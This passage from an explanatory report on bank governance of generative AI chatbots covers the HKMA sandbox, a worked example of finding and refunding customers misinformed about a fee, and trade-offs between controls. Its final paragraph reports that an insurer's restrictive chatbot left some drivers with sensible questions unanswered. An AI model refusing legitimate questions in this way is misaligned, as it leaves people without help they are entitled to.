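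The next round is still mostly at the planning stage. HKMA's August 2026 announcement, *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, lists 36 uses at 30 financial institutions, with technical trials due to start later that year. Hang Seng Bank intends to test an "AI judge" that reviews a chatbot's replies before customers see them, according to 信報's *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*. The bank's reported match of over 90% between extracted data and reference data comes from an earlier test on invented fraud cases, so it is not evidence that the judge works.

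### Finding and compensating misinformed customers

Suppose a supplier updates the bank's model on 1 March, the assistant starts telling customers who never opted in that their $35 fee stands, and the bank discovers this on 31 March. The bank should immediately restore the previous version or send fee questions to staff, and preserve the logs before they are routinely deleted. If part of the service has to stop, Consumer Reports asks firms to tell customers promptly which functions are affected, through a channel that does not depend on the faulty system.

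The bank then has to find the customers who received the wrong answer. Searching the transcripts for a particular sentence would miss many of them, because the model's wording varies. Starting from the account records is more reliable. For example, if 4,000 customers asked about fees in March and 600 of them had no opt-in on record, staff can read those 600 conversations and might find the wrong answer in 450.

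If the cause had been an outdated document, the bank could instead use records that link each response to its source material to find every answer that used that document. HKMA lists such records among the ways to manage misinformation. They would help less here, because the model may have had the right document and misread it.

The bank owes the 450 customers $15,750 and can pay it straight into their accounts. If it invites them to claim instead and one in ten responds, it will pay $1,575 and leave 405 people without their money. The message with the payment should be in the language of the original chat, explain the mistake, and give a direct way to reach a person. It should also invite customers to report further losses, since the bank cannot see whether someone borrowed elsewhere to cover the fee.

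The other 150 customers received a correct answer, but the bank still needs to check that their refunds arrived. It also has to find out why it charged 600 accounts without an opt-in. The assistant's error has exposed an older fault in the fee system, and the bank also owes refunds to any other customers who may have paid the same fee without asking about it.

Some errors favour the customer. If the assistant promised a refund to someone who had opted in, honouring the promise is usually cheaper than disputing it. Air Canada could have honoured its chatbot's promise to Moffatt.

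The bank may be able to recover some of the cost from the supplier, but customers should not have to wait for that dispute to end. Finally, the bank should add the failed conversations to its test set to catch the same error in a later version before release.

### When the requirements conflict

A control that improves one result can make another worse. One Hong Kong bank found that a smaller model took about half as long to respond as a larger one from the same family and achieved about 80% of its performance. The HKMA considers the smaller model more efficient for real-time conversations with customers. The UK's Government Digital Service, by contrast, accepted slower answers for GOV.UK Chat. If "performance" meant correct answers and the larger model got 95% right, the smaller one would get only 76% right. A customer disputing a fee would probably prefer to wait a few more seconds for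 the more accurate model.

Measures against bias can also hide information that the bank needs. The HKMA gives the example of software that changes a question about "an elderly retiree" into one about "an individual with a low-risk tolerance and fixed income" before the model reads it. The change is meant to prevent assumptions based on age, but it introduces the assumption that retired people avoid risk and removes a possible sign that the customer is vulnerable. A bank using such a filter should check the original message for signs of vulnerability before applying it.

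The bank needs chat records to compensate customers affected by a fault. If it deletes chats after 30 days and discovers a fault that has occurred at a steady rate for 90 days, it has lost the records of about two-thirds of the affected conversations. But keeping full transcripts for years would expose more personal information in a breach. The bank could instead delete transcripts earlier and keep a short record of the account, subject, model version, answer and action. This would usually be enough to find and repay customers, though it would not settle a dispute over the assistant's exact words.

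The release decision can create a conflict between handoffs and queues. If the assistant fails its accuracy test, all fee questions go to staff under the table's rules. With each agent handling ten conversations an hour, 4,000 fee questions a month would take 400 hours, or about three full-time agents. Without extra staff, everyone would wait longer, including people reporting fraud, and the bank might fail its escalation test. The bank could instead have code check the consent record and send staff only the 600 customers with no opt-in, which would take 60 hours.

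The insurer in Singapore put caution first, limiting its chatbot to ten consecutive questions and adding strict guardrails. These restrictions probably reduced the risk of dangerous advice, but some drivers with sensible questions got no answer.
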